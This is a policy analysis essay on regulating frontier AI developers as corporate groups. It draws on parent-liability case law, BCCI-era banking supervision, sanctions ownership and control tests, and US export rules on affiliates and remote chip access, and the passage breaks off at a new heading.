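*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that frontier safety law should focus more on large developers as organisations than on single models or their uses. The law would apply to a developer because of its own characteristics, such as its spending, and the developer's duties would cover its risky activities as a whole. The paper's sample wording uses an illustrative threshold of $1 billion, and applies to anyone who spent more than that on developing broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one.

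They argue in part that training compute is a poor guide to danger. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from September 2024, could outperform many frontier models in maths and coding, but almost certainly fell below the 10^26 threshold. Models of this type also do better when they have longer to think about a question, which uses compute after training. Training compute is also difficult to count, because a legislator has to decide whether to include the compute used to generate training data, to repeat a failed run, or to run a model that keeps learning while customers use it. Two states with the same threshold could decide differently and disagree about whether a model is covered.

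Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that some dangers don't come from any one model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, or hire someone who sabotages its security systems. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart, for example when a highly capable agent with no secret knowledge of biological weapons is combined with a much weaker model that has it. They compare AI developers to banks, where a failure in the firm's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. By contrast, what a drug manufacturer does after a drug leaves the factory doesn't usually make that drug more dangerous.

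Regulating the organisation would also avoid arguments about when a modified model counts as a new one. The developer could report at regular intervals on dangerous capabilities in any model it was training, storing or deploying. That would include the stronger model that Devco keeps for its own engineers.

Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, is also dissatisfied with compute thresholds but prefers a definition based on dangerous capabilities, which a federal body would keep up to date. Ball and Ramakrishnan had already given two reasons to doubt this approach: experts disagree about how to measure such capabilities, and a developer might avoid looking for them if finding them would bring it under the law.

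A spending test has weaknesses too. It would miss many of the companies that mattered if dangerous capabilities spread to cheap models. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this. They say the largest developers would still need their own rules, but acknowledge having no very good answer for the rest.

A group could also avoid the $1 billion trigger by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. If three subsidiaries spent $400 million each, none would reach the trigger, though the group would have spent $1.2 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law already has ways to treat related companies as one, such as the common-control tests in banking regulation, and that evasion would be obvious because so few companies are at the frontier. But a regulator may see that a group has split its spending and still lack the power to count it together. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording doesn't give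 regulators that power, so a legislature adopting it would need to add a clause that does.

California and New York have since passed the kind of mixed law that Ball and Ramakrishnan had described as a possible intermediate step. A company comes under these laws by training a single model above the threshold, but many of its duties concern how it manages risk as an organisation.

### Adding up revenue, and perhaps compute

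The state laws do add affiliates together when they measure revenue. A large frontier developer, which owes most of the duties, is one that "together with its affiliates" had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Trainco has no outside customers, but it is a large developer because Saleco has $5 billion in revenue. The Illinois General Assembly's bill has the same test. *The Frontier Act*, a federal bill from the Office of Rep. Trahan, would also count a developer together with its affiliates, but over 36 months.

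Counting affiliates' revenue stops a rich group from making its developer look small. A start-up with no sales can also become a large developer when a company with $10 billion in revenue takes control of it. The bipartisan federal draft of June 2026 would go further and, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes, add a revenue threshold to the basic definition of a frontier developer. A company below that threshold would presumably owe no frontier duties at all, so how the law counted affiliates would matter even more.

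The size of the group affects only how the law classifies Trainco. Saleco doesn't have to publish a framework, Devco doesn't have to make Trainco comply, and the main penalties apply only to the large frontier developer. New York also requires a large developer to name some of its owners, but gives those owners no safety duties.

Whether a company is an affiliate depends on control, which neither California nor New York defines. Devco's subsidiaries are clearly affiliates of one another. It is less clear whether Cloudco, which holds 40% of Devco's shares and all of its chips, is an affiliate. If the founders also controlled a shipping company, its revenue might also count, because the definition includes companies under common control.

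Compute is harder to add up. Suppose Trainco trains a base model with 6 × 10^25 operations and hands it to a sister company, Tuneco, which spends another 6 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. The finished model has used 1.2 × 10^26 operations. It is probably a frontier model, because California and New York count later training as well as the original run. But they define a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute on the model to meet the threshold. Each company has used only half of the total, so on a literal reading neither is a frontier developer.

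New York's law gives a partial answer, because it defines a person to include a "group of persons acting in concert", which fits Trainco and Tuneco well. The Illinois bill uses the same definition, so the same answer should work there. California's law is the least helpful, because the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation, doesn't define "person". A court could perhaps find that Devco had "initiated the training" and intended to use the full amount through its subsidiaries.

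Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, address this problem by allowing a developer to include several legal entities "in formal partnership". They would count the compute that a developer buys from others. They also suggest counting models that the same developer recently released for free, for example in the six months before a new project began. Otherwise Trainco could publish its half-trained model and Tuneco could use it as a free public resource. But sister companies can cooperate on their parent's instructions without a formal partnership. Legislators could close that gap by reusing the wording they use for revenue, so that a developer's compute is counted together with that of its affiliates.

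The gap matters most for models that only just cross the threshold. A group would need 30 companies to divide a run of 3 × 10^27 operations so that none exceeded 10^26, and a court would be unlikely to accept that as an ordinary business arrangement. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that a company is very unlikely to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it. But a group could split the work between affiliates without lying, by describing the arrangement openly and claiming that it was lawful.

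### When a parent answers for its subsidiary

A company's thin funding hardly matters under California's penalties, since any company that can train a frontier model can probably pay $1 million. It would matter much more if thousands of people sued after a disaster, or if fines grew with the cost of the model.

SB 1047, the Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, had penalties of the second kind. For violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, they could reach 10% of the cost of the training compute, and 30% for a repeat violation. The text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* also has a clause on corporate groups, which SB 53 lacks. Courts would have had to disregard the separation between affiliates and hold them jointly liable if the affiliates had structured the group to "purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability"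 and the structure hindered recovering penalties or damages or obtaining a court order. California could then have collected the whole sum from Saleco. But it would have had to prove why the group had chosen its structure, and Devco might have used years of tax advice to argue that the reason was tax.

Without a rule on which company in a group owes the duty, a regulator or a victim has to rely on general rules about parent companies, which vary a good deal. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the federal government wanted a food company to help pay for cleaning up a chemical plant in Michigan that its subsidiary had once owned and run. The US Supreme Court held that a parent does not become liable merely because it owns a subsidiary and supervises it in the normal way. It is liable for the subsidiary's actions only if a court can pierce the corporate veil, which American courts rarely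 do without fraud or a similar abuse. However, a parent is liable in its own right if it ran the facility itself, and in particular if it managed the operations related to pollution. The Court sent the case back for more findings about a manager who worked only for the parent but had played a conspicuous part in handling the plant's environmental problems.

Suppose a safety law made whoever operated a training run liable for it, and Devco's chief scientist, who had no job at Trainco, decided which tests to skip. A court that followed *Bestfoods* might then hold Devco directly liable. If she also had a job at Trainco, the court would normally presume that she was acting for Trainco. Devco could therefore reduce its risk of liability by giving her a title at Trainco as well.

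EU competition law uses ownership as a starting point in deciding whether a parent company is liable for its subsidiary's conduct. The law applies to an "undertaking", an economic unit that can consist of several companies. The European Commission fined the parent of a Dutch chemicals group, along with several subsidiaries, for a cartel in an animal feed additive. In *Akzo Nobel* (2009), the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that when a parent owns all of a subsidiary, the Commission may presume that the parent has decisive influence over it. The parent can try to prove otherwise but seldom succeeds. If the presumption stands, the maximum fine is 10% of the whole group's turnover.

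The same court decided two cases in 2021 that would matter for AI groups. It applied the presumption to the bank Goldman Sachs, whose funds had held all the votes in a cable manufacturer, though for part of that time they did not hold all the shares. In *Sumal*, it allowed a cartel victim to claim against a subsidiary for the parent's wrongdoing if the two belonged to one economic unit and the subsidiary's business was connected to the cartel. A similar rule would help country F, where Saleco might be the only company in the group with a bank account.

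In English law, a parent company's liability depends on what it did or claimed to do. In *Vedanta v Lungowe* (2019), more than 1,800 Zambian villagers sued a Zambian mining company and its British parent, Vedanta, alleging that a copper mine had polluted their water. The UK Supreme Court let the case go ahead in England. It held that a parent can owe a duty of care to people its subsidiary harms if it takes over, supervises or advises on the relevant operations. The judges gave weight to published material in which Vedanta accepted responsibility for environmental standards across the group. They added that a parent might be liable if it claimed to supervise its subsidiaries and then failed to do so. The parties settled in 2021, so no court decided whether Vedanta had been negligent.

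Safety frameworks could become evidence of the same kind. If Devco promises that a group committee will review every model before release, people harmed by a model could argue that Devco took responsibility for that model's safety. Devco's lawyers might then advise it to promise as little as the law allows.

| Rule | When the parent answers | How Devco might try to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| *Bestfoods*, United States | It abused the subsidiary's separate status, or ran the facility itself | Leave decisions to people with posts at Trainco |
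| *Akzo Nobel*, EU competition law | It had decisive influence, presumed if it owns the whole subsidiary | Sell part of Trainco and stop directing it |
| *Vedanta*, England | It took charge of the relevant activity, supervised it or claimed to | Keep out of safety decisions and promise little |

The American and English rules give a parent some reason to avoid involvement in its subsidiaries. That is bad for AI safety, because Devco's board sets Trainco's budget and can delay a release. The EU presumption mostly removes this incentive, since Devco would be liable whether or not it had supervised Trainco, but it can also make a parent liable for something it knew nothing about. That seems acceptable for subsidiaries that Devco owns outright and could have supervised. It would be harder to justify for Holdco, which shares ownership of Devco with Cloudco, but the presumption wouldn't apply to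 Holdco's 60% stake. A regulator would have to show from votes, appointments and actual decisions that Holdco had decisive influence.

### The collapse of BCCI

Parent liability mostly helps after something has gone wrong. A regulator needs to see what is happening across the group to notice trouble earlier, and no regulator had that view of the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI).

BCCI was a banking group founded in 1972. Its holding company was registered in Luxembourg and owned two main banks, one registered in Luxembourg and the other in the Cayman Islands. Its managers ran most of the business from London, and it grew to operate in about 70 countries. Luxembourg's supervisor was responsible for a bank that did almost all its business elsewhere, and had no authority over the holding company because that company was not a bank. The Bank of England supervised the British branches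 but treated Luxembourg as the home authority. Until 1987, different firms audited the two main banks. BCCI could therefore hide bad loans and losses by moving them around the group.

Supervisors from several countries began meeting to discuss BCCI in the late 1980s, but none of them took responsibility for the whole group. In June 1991 the auditors gave the Bank of England a report describing huge fraud, and on 5 July regulators in several countries closed the bank together. Depositors and other creditors were owed billions of dollars and waited years to recover part of their money.

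In 1992 the Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors from major economies, responded with four minimum standards:

- A home-country authority capable of supervising the whole group should supervise every international bank.
- A bank should get consent from both its home authority and the host authority before opening an establishment abroad.
- The home authority should be able to obtain information from the bank's foreign establishments.
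- If a host authority finds that a bank does not meet these standards, it can restrict the bank's activities or refuse to let it open.

The Committee had recommended supervising whole groups since 1983 and still could not bind any country. But the fourth standard gave home authorities a reason to comply, because their banks could otherwise lose access to foreign markets. Governments also changed their own laws. In 1991 Congress generally required foreign banks opening in the United States to have their whole group supervised by their home country. In 1995 the EU required a bank's head office to be in the same member state as its registered office, which would have ruled out BCCI's structure, since it was registered in Luxembourg but managed from London.

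### Supervising an AI group as a whole

If AI regulators followed the first Basel standard, one state would be responsible for supervising Devco's whole group. D is the natural choice because the managers are there. Its regulator would see Trainco's test results, Modelco's security records and Saleco's incident reports, wherever those companies were registered. Since D's inspectors can't enter other countries without permission, D would have to require Devco to collect this information from its subsidiaries.

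Requiring consent for every new establishment would be harder to copy, because banks need licences, while an AI developer can usually set up a subsidiary without asking a safety regulator. It might be enough for Devco to notify D before moving training or the weights to another company in the group. New York already has a small version of this, since a large developer must renew its disclosure statement whenever a frontier model changes owner.

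Host countries could copy the fourth standard if they had the power to exclude models. F could accept D's supervision of the group and ask Devco for little more, but refuse access to developers whose home state supervised only one subsidiary. F would have to judge whether D could actually supervise the group, which is where the arrangements for BCCI failed.

Auditors also need access to the whole group. The Illinois General Assembly's bill gives auditors access to all materials reasonably necessary for their annual audits, which could include records that Modelco holds. But the bill's ban on financial ties between auditor and developer doesn't mention the developer's parent, so an auditor with shares in Devco might argue that it could still audit Trainco.

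Banking supervisors can use consolidated accounts, which combine the assets and debts of a whole group. AI safety has no real equivalent. Casper and colleagues propose that developers produce itemised, auditable reports of the cost and compute behind each model. D could use such reports to check whether Trainco and Tuneco had worked on the same model, but not whether either had tested it properly.

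D could therefore make Devco responsible for the group's safety framework, for reporting incidents that any subsidiary learns of, and for fines that a subsidiary fails to pay. Trainco would still have to run the tests, and Modelco would still have to protect the weights. If Devco then moved the weights to a new subsidiary in another country, its duties in D would stay the same.

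## What sanctions law shows about following ownership

Officials who enforce economic sanctions have been tracing chains of company ownership for decades, often while owners rearrange their holdings to avoid sanctions. They usually do this to extend restrictions on a blacklisted person to the companies that person owns. Less often, they use ownership to apply a home state's duties abroad, as when a foreign company has to follow American rules because an American owns it.

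Frontier safety duties are closer to the less common use of ownership in sanctions law, which is to impose duties on foreign companies that a country's nationals control. The United States has done this through its sanctions on Cuba and Iran. Country B would likewise want to make Devco, which its nationals control, test its models and report incidents as a company in B must, rather than cut Devco off from trade.

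### Foreign subsidiaries under the Cuba and Iran rules

The Cuba rules put foreign subsidiaries directly under American law. eCFR's *Person subject to the jurisdiction of the United States* (1985), an entry in the online edition of US federal regulations, defines those who must obey the rules to include American citizens, residents and companies, as well as any company, "wherever organized or doing business", that they own or control. A Canadian company with an American parent therefore breaks American law itself if it trades with Cuba without permission.

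The Iran rules originally applied only to "US persons", a term that includes an American company's foreign branches but not its separately incorporated foreign subsidiaries. In August 2012 Congress told the president to extend the rules to those subsidiaries. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs most US sanctions, published the new rule in the Federal Register (2012) that December.

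The current text, in eCFR's *Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations* (2012), forbids a foreign company that a US person owns or controls to deal with Iran in ways that would be illegal for an American. The company must have known what it was doing, or had reason to know. A US person owns or controls a company if they meet any one of three tests:

- They hold at least half of its equity, by votes or by value.
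- They hold a majority of the seats on its board.
- They otherwise control its actions, policies or personnel decisions.

The duty falls on the foreign subsidiary, but its American owner is liable for the civil penalty. OFAC's *What is the prohibition on U.S.-owned or -controlled foreign entities* (2018) explains that the owner faces the same penalties as if it had made the deal itself. The government can therefore collect in the United States even if the subsidiary has no office or bank account there. Under a similar rule, country B could fine the founders for Devco's failure to report an incident without sending anyone to D.

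The definition would work less well in country A, because the value test would make Fund liable for Holdco's breaches even though the founders can outvote Fund. A safety law that penalises owners should drop that test and rely on votes, board seats and actual control.

Congress also let American owners avoid the new penalties by selling the subsidiary, or ending their business with it, by 6 February 2013. That made sense for sanctions, because a sale ended the American connection to the trade with Iran. The same exemption could be counterproductive in a safety law. If the founders sold their shares to someone in a country without safety duties, Devco would still have the same model but fewer obligations. B could reduce this risk by making the founders answerable for a year or two after a sale, at least for models that Devco trained while they controlled it.

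A safety law would also require a subsidiary to act, whereas it can obey the Iran rule by turning down a deal. Devco would have to pay for tests and send information to B, and D might restrict what it could send. Foreign courts have sometimes resisted American rules for subsidiaries even without that complication.

The United States has rarely used ownership to extend sanctions duties to foreign companies. According to the *OFAC Consolidated Note on 560.215 and 560.556*, the Iran programme is the only one under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act that applies most of the prohibitions on Americans to every foreign company they own or control. The Cuba rules also reach such companies, but under an older statute.

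### The 50 percent rule

OFAC's main blacklist names people and companies whose property Americans must freeze. Under OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* (2014), the freeze also covers any company in which those on the list own half or more, directly or indirectly. This 50 percent rule applies even if OFAC has not named the company.

OFAC adds together the stakes of everyone on the sanctions list, even if they have nothing to do with one another. Crowell & Moring's *OFAC Changes Its Mind on Aggregate SDN Ownership* describes how the 2014 guidance reversed OFAC's earlier position, so that two listed people with 25% each became enough to block a company.

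The rule does not count control. Cleary Gottlieb's *OFAC Issues New Guidance on Entities Owned by Blocked Persons* gives the example of a company that a listed person controls with 45% of the shares. The rule does not block that company or count its shares in other companies toward blocking them. OFAC may still list such companies by name, so it warns Americans to be careful with them. The United States therefore combines an automatic rule for ownership with case-by-case decisions about control.

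Applying the rule falls mostly to private companies, and even large ones make mistakes. *Old Rule, New Risk* (Torres, 2026) describes a 2023 settlement in which Microsoft paid OFAC after supplying software and services to customers it should have blocked. Its screening had missed companies that were not on the sanctions list but were majority-owned by people who were.

### European tests of control

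The European Union's asset freezes use the same 50% threshold and add stakes together, but they also cover control. EU guidance lists signs of control, such as the power to appoint most of the board or a right to use the company's assets. Under the guidance, money paid to a company that a listed person owns or controls is presumed to benefit that person unless the company shows otherwise.

Under the British test, set out in HM Treasury's *Ownership and Control Test in UK Financial Sanctions Regulations* (2026), a sanctioned person owns or controls a company if either of two conditions is met. The first is that the person holds more than 50% of the shares or votes, or the right to appoint or remove most of the board. The second is that it is reasonable to expect that the person could, if they chose, get the company to do what they wanted in most cases or in significant respects.

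For the first condition, Britain counts each holder's stake separately (Osborne Clarke, *Sanctions and export control*, 2026, summarising an official comparison with the American rules). If two sanctioned people each own 30% of a company, the American rule adds their stakes together and blocks the company, but neither person passes the British share threshold. HM Treasury is considering whether to combine stakes too and lower the threshold to "50% or more".

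The second condition covers unused power. In HM Treasury's example, a sanctioned founder gives all his shares to three associates and resigns as a director. An earlier deed still lets him choose most of the board, but he has not used it and the directors appear to run the company without him. HM Treasury says there is good reason to believe he could take control if he wanted to, so the company would probably still be subject to the freeze.

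### Mints and the cases that followed

This condition is harder to apply when someone's influence comes from political office. In *Mints -v- PJSC National Bank Trust & Anr* (Court of Appeal, 2023), two Russian banks were suing the businessman Boris Mints and others in England over an alleged conspiracy, and the defendants wanted to halt the case because of sanctions. One question was whether President Putin or the governor of Russia's central bank, both under British sanctions, controlled National Bank Trust through their offices.

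Debevoise's *New Decision on UK Sanctions “Ownership and Control” Test* (2023) reports that the court read the test broadly, to cover any company in which a sanctioned person "calls the shots". The judges accepted that this might mean "every company in Russia was 'controlled' by Mr Putin", in which case British businesses would have to treat them all as sanctioned. The court thought ministers and Parliament should change the wording if they disliked that result. These remarks did not bind later judges, because they were not necessary to decide the case, but lawyers could hardly ignore them.

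The government responded with guidance, quoted by Comsure, that Putin does not control every entity in the Russian economy "merely by virtue of his occupation of the Russian Presidency". English judges also narrowed the test in *Litasco* (2023) and *Hellard* (2024). According to Simmons & Simmons' *Ownership and control of Russian entities*, the judges looked for evidence of particular kinds of control, such as a legal right to direct the company, actual current influence over it, or a legal means of obtaining control later.

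*Hellard* sorted control into four categories by whether it was legal or practical and whether it existed now or might arise in future. This clarified the question but did not settle it. In a 2025 judgment published by The National Archives, bankruptcy trustees were still worried about what the *Mints* remarks meant for National Bank Trust.

In 2026 the British government asked businesses how they were coping with its sanctions test for ownership and control. OFSI's *Ownership and control*, a summary from Britain's financial sanctions office, reports 42 responses. Companies described paying for outside legal advice and delaying decisions when they had little information. They most often had difficulty with Russian cases, state-linked companies, politically connected people and trusts. HM Treasury suspects that some businesses refuse customers who might be a problem, because they can be penalised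 for breaches they had no reason to suspect. The government has left the test unchanged while it considers what to do.

A safety law that used the British wording could have the same problem. A powerful government can influence almost any company on its territory, so a court might conclude that the head of government controls every developer there. Legislators could avoid this by excluding influence that comes only from public office, while still counting the state's shares, board seats and contractual rights.

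### The Affiliates Rule

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricts exports to foreign companies on several lists, the best known of which is the Entity List. Until September 2025, listing a company did not restrict its legally separate subsidiaries. The department explained in the Federal Register (2025) that listed companies could set up new subsidiaries to get around the restrictions, and officials then had to find and list those too.

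The Affiliates Rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025, extended the restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by listed parties. If several listed owners faced different restrictions, the strictest applied. A subsidiary could ask the Bureau for an exemption if it could show that it posed little risk of passing goods to its owner.

The rule is based on ownership, not control. It extends to companies below a listed company in the ownership chain but, as Kharon explains, not to the listed company's parent. If the United States put Devco on the Entity List, the rule would cover Trainco, Modelco and Saleco but not Holdco. Holdco could then set up a new company alongside Devco and move the engineers there. A safety law could prevent this by starting from the ultimate parent, or by covering all the affiliates of any company that has trained a frontier model.

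Exporters must find out who owns their customers, and they can be liable for good-faith mistakes. If an exporter knows that a company on a restricted-party list owns part of a customer but cannot find out how much, it must determine the size of the stake, obtain a licence or find an exemption before shipping. A significant minority stake or a shared director does not trigger the restrictions, but the exporter is supposed to investigate further.

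The Bureau expected the change to the Entity List to produce about 170 extra licence applications a year. That estimate leaves out most of the work, because exporters also have to check customers whose orders turn out not to need a licence. The government's screening list no longer identifies every restricted company.

A safety law could usefully borrow sanctions law's treatment of unknown owners. If a developer could not or would not show who owned it, the law could presume that it was covered. The developer usually has better access to its ownership records than a regulator does, and the presumption would give it a reason to produce them.

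### How owners get below the threshold

The best-known stake just below half resulted from a negotiation with OFAC. In April 2018 the United States sanctioned the Russian businessman Oleg Deripaska, the energy and metals group En+, and Rusal, a large aluminium producer that En+ controlled. In January 2019 it lifted the sanctions on the companies, but not on Deripaska, after he agreed to cut his stake in En+ from about 70% to 44.95%.

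OFAC addressed control as well as the percentage owned. The settlement limited Deripaska to 35% of the votes in En+ and gave independent directors eight of the 12 seats on its board. Independent trustees would vote some of the shares held by others, including members of his family. Even so, the House of Representatives voted 362–53 against the deal, but opponents in the Senate won only 57 of the 60 votes they needed. The *New York Times* reported that Deripaska and his allies would together still own a majority of En+.

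The companies changed in response to the sanctions, and the restrictions on voting may have mattered more than the size of the stake. Officials could negotiate those restrictions because they had listed the companies by name. Under the automatic rule alone, Deripaska could in principle have freed the companies while keeping control of them, by genuinely selling enough shares outside US jurisdiction to take his stake below 50%.

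Other owners transfer property to relatives. OFAC's *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (2026) describes one sanctioned businessman who put his private jet into a trust for his wife and kept flying in it. Another, Vladimir Potanin, transferred a Cypriot company to four foundations in Liechtenstein, each benefiting one of his children. OFAC concluded that he still had an interest in the foundations. OFAC also fined GVA Capital, a venture capital firm in San Francisco, about $216 million for managing a sanctioned Russian's investment through his nephew.

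OFAC says it has found "numerous instances" of concealed interests but gives no total. Enforcement cases cannot show how common concealment is, because they include only the owners whom officials caught. They also provide little evidence of how many owners make genuine sales to get below the threshold.

Sanctions penalties are so severe that owners have an unusually strong motive to avoid them. A founder might give shares to a cousin to protect a fortune, but would be less likely to do that to avoid publishing a safety framework. Founders would have more reason to give shares away if a safety law made owners pay for a catastrophe or let officials stop a model's development.

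OFAC's efforts to stop sham transfers have made the American rule less certain. The law firm Davis Polk argues that the 2026 guidance erodes the "bright line" between ownership and control, because OFAC may now treat a company as blocked when a sanctioned person can still direct it or benefit from it after a transfer. The firm also complains that the guidance gives no examples of how to clear a suspicious transaction. Jenner & Block's *The 50% Rule Is Dead; Long Live the 50% Rule* describes a lawyer who paid $1,092,000 to settle a case over a trust, even though he had legal advice that the trust did not appear to be blocked.

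### Certainty against reach

The main rules differ in several ways.

| Rule | Ownership threshold | Are different holders added together? | Is control enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Treasury's 50 percent rule | 50% or more | Yes | Not automatically |
| EU asset freezes | 50% or more | Yes | Yes |
| UK asset freezes | More than 50% of shares or votes | No | Yes |
| Affiliates Rule | 50% or more | Yes | No, but it calls for further checks |
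| US rule on subsidiaries dealing with Iran | 50% or more, by votes or value | The text doesn't say | Yes |

A test based only on share ownership would miss some of the organizations that control leading AI developers. Under a version of the 50 percent rule, OpenAI would have had no single owner after its 2025 restructuring. The British test, which counts the power to appoint directors, would have identified the OpenAI Foundation. At Anthropic, it would identify the Long-Term Benefit Trust and probably also the founders' company.

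Sanctions officials have a good reason to prefer a simple threshold. Every bank and exporter has to apply the rules to customers whose internal arrangements it can't see, and may have to decide within hours. A frontier safety law would cover far fewer companies, and each developer would mainly have to classify itself. It knows who appoints its directors, and a regulator could ask for the relevant contracts. The uncertainty of a control test would therefore be less of a problem in AI safety law than in sanctions law.

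Cases like Cloudco's influence over Devco would still be open to argument. The law could automatically cover anyone who holds at least half the votes or can appoint most of the board, and let the regulator name other controllers after hearing from them. This would give most developers a clear answer and confine the arguments to unusual cases. It would also let regulators deal with someone who had deliberately stopped at 49% of the votes.

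The consequences of a mistake also differ. If a bank wrongly treats a company as sanctioned, the company may lose access to its money. Wrongly treating Cloudco as a controller would matter little if Cloudco only had to disclose its contracts, but could be very unfair if it had to pay for Devco's breaches.

### A rule traded away

The Affiliates Rule was in force for six weeks before the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended it for a year on 10 November 2025. Egan, Fisch and colleagues, in *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*, explain that the suspension was part of a trade deal in which China agreed to suspend new export controls on rare earths and related measures. Although the deal was with China, the suspension covered companies with listed owners from any country.

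The law firm Baker McKenzie noted that the suspension depended on the trade deal remaining in good standing, and advised exporters to prepare for the rule's return. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) then postponed that return from November until 10 January 2027. According to Kharon, the US Treasury Secretary had signalled the extension in September, citing efforts to reach a broader agreement with China.

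A safety law aimed at foreign-owned developers could become a bargaining chip in the same way. The owners' government would have a reason to ask for the law to be suspended, and other parts of the regulating government might care more about minerals or tariffs. Suspending it for even a few months could leave a regulator without incident reports while a dangerous model is being released.

A law that follows a country's own nationals abroad would probably provoke less opposition from the owners' government, since that government wrote it. But the government might still relax the law as part of a diplomatic deal. In January 2016, under the nuclear agreement with Iran, the United States gave American companies' foreign subsidiaries general permission to trade with Iran. It withdrew the permission in 2018 after leaving the agreement. Governments use sanctions partly to extract concessions, so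 they expect to lift them. A safety duty has no such purpose, and legislators could make that clear by applying the same test to owners from every country.

Putting the duty in a statute would also help, because the Bureau could suspend the Affiliates Rule without consulting the public or asking Congress. Even a statute is not completely secure, since in 2025 President Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement of the law requiring TikTok's sale. If a government suspended the ownership test, a developer also covered because of its headquarters or customers would still owe safety duties.

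## Rules that look at who owns the customer

The Affiliates Rule governed who could receive restricted American goods, but an AI company can rent chips in someone else's data centre without receiving any. Until November 2026, American export law treated buying and renting differently. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore needed a licence to buy the most advanced AI chips, but it could rent the same chips from a nearby data centre without one.

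The Bureau of Industry and Security narrowed that gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. It applies to data centres in any foreign country, and whether a supplier needs a licence depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered. No earlier AI rule had moved so clearly from the location of the chips to the ownership of the company using them.

### Why renting did not count as exporting

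In January 2009 the Bureau issued an opinion that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that the Bureau treated software similarly. An American company could let foreigners use a program on its server without exporting it, provided they could not download the program and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. On this reasoning, shipping a chip to Malaysia was an export to Malaysia, but letting a customer in Shanghai use that chip remotely was not an export.

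The opinion mattered much more once chips were scarce and China could not freely import them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls cloud access "a path of least resistance" for companies trying to get around limits on physical exports.

On 12 January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give the Bureau explicit power over remote access. The bill responded to what many saw as a gap in the Bureau's authority, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The November rule doesn't need a new statute. It regulates the supply of chips to the data centre, and whether the supplier needs a licence depends on who the data centre's customers are. Wiley concludes that the rule narrows the Bureau's old position on cloud computing but doesn't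 completely reverse it.

The new rule appears not to cover a Chinese-owned company that rents chips in Virginia, because chips that stay in the United States are never exported, though other controls might apply. The bill would address this more directly. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, one of the bill's aims is to bring some foreign access to American data centres under export control.

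### When a supplier needs a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets out the main test. A supplier needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that advanced chips will go to a data centre providing a significant volume of computing power, directly or indirectly, to a restricted customer. A customer is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the list of countries under an American arms embargo. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) counts more than 20 of these countries, including China, Iran and North Korea. The Bureau decides each application case by case, so it does not automatically refuse a licence to supply a restricted customer.

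In American export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it when a supplier deliberately avoids learning the facts. Suppose a supplier ships 5,000 chips to a new data centre whose only announced tenant is a Chinese-owned company. The supplier could not escape the rule by leaving the tenant's name out of the sales contract. The word "indirectly" also matters because a data centre might rent its chips to a cloud reseller in Singapore that then rents them to a company in China.

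The Bureau expects exporters, data centres and foreign chip factories to investigate thoroughly whether anyone in the listed countries owns a stake in their customers or controls them, even through other companies. This is wider than the licence test. A Chinese shareholder with 20% of a customer would not usually be its parent, but the supplier is still expected to look into the stake.

### About 760 chips

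"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that the Bureau adopted for its chip controls in 2023. A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. If the chip can work at several levels of precision, the highest result counts. The data centre's total is the sum for all the chips it provides to restricted customers.

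Nvidia's H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying 989 by 16 gives a total processing performance of about 15,800, so about 760 H100s reach the threshold of 12 million. The newer B200 has a total processing performance of about 36,000, so 334 are enough.

That is a small cluster by frontier standards. At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, 760 H100s would take more than ten years to perform the 10^26 operations that make a company a frontier developer in California and New York. They could reach the European Union's threshold of 10^25 in about a year. The rule therefore covers many customers that no American frontier safety law would cover.

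An operator might try to stay below the threshold by dividing the work between buildings. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule counts "linked data centers" together, meaning facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Four linked sites with 200 H100s each would therefore exceed the limit. The rule works well against a divided training run, because the chips have to keep exchanging results. It works less well against a company running a finished model, because each site can answer its own users without exchanging data with the others. If an operator kept ten sites with 700 H100s each properly separate, a restricted customer could perhaps use 7,000 chips without a licence.

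The Bureau's introduction to the rule is also unclear about whether an operator must add together the computing power its customers rent. It describes computing power for "an entity" in one place and refers to "companies" in another. Ten unrelated Chinese-owned start-ups renting 80 H100s each would exceed the threshold if the operator had to combine them, but not if it could count each one separately. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and how customers are counted to be important topics in industry comments.

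### Chips that are already abroad

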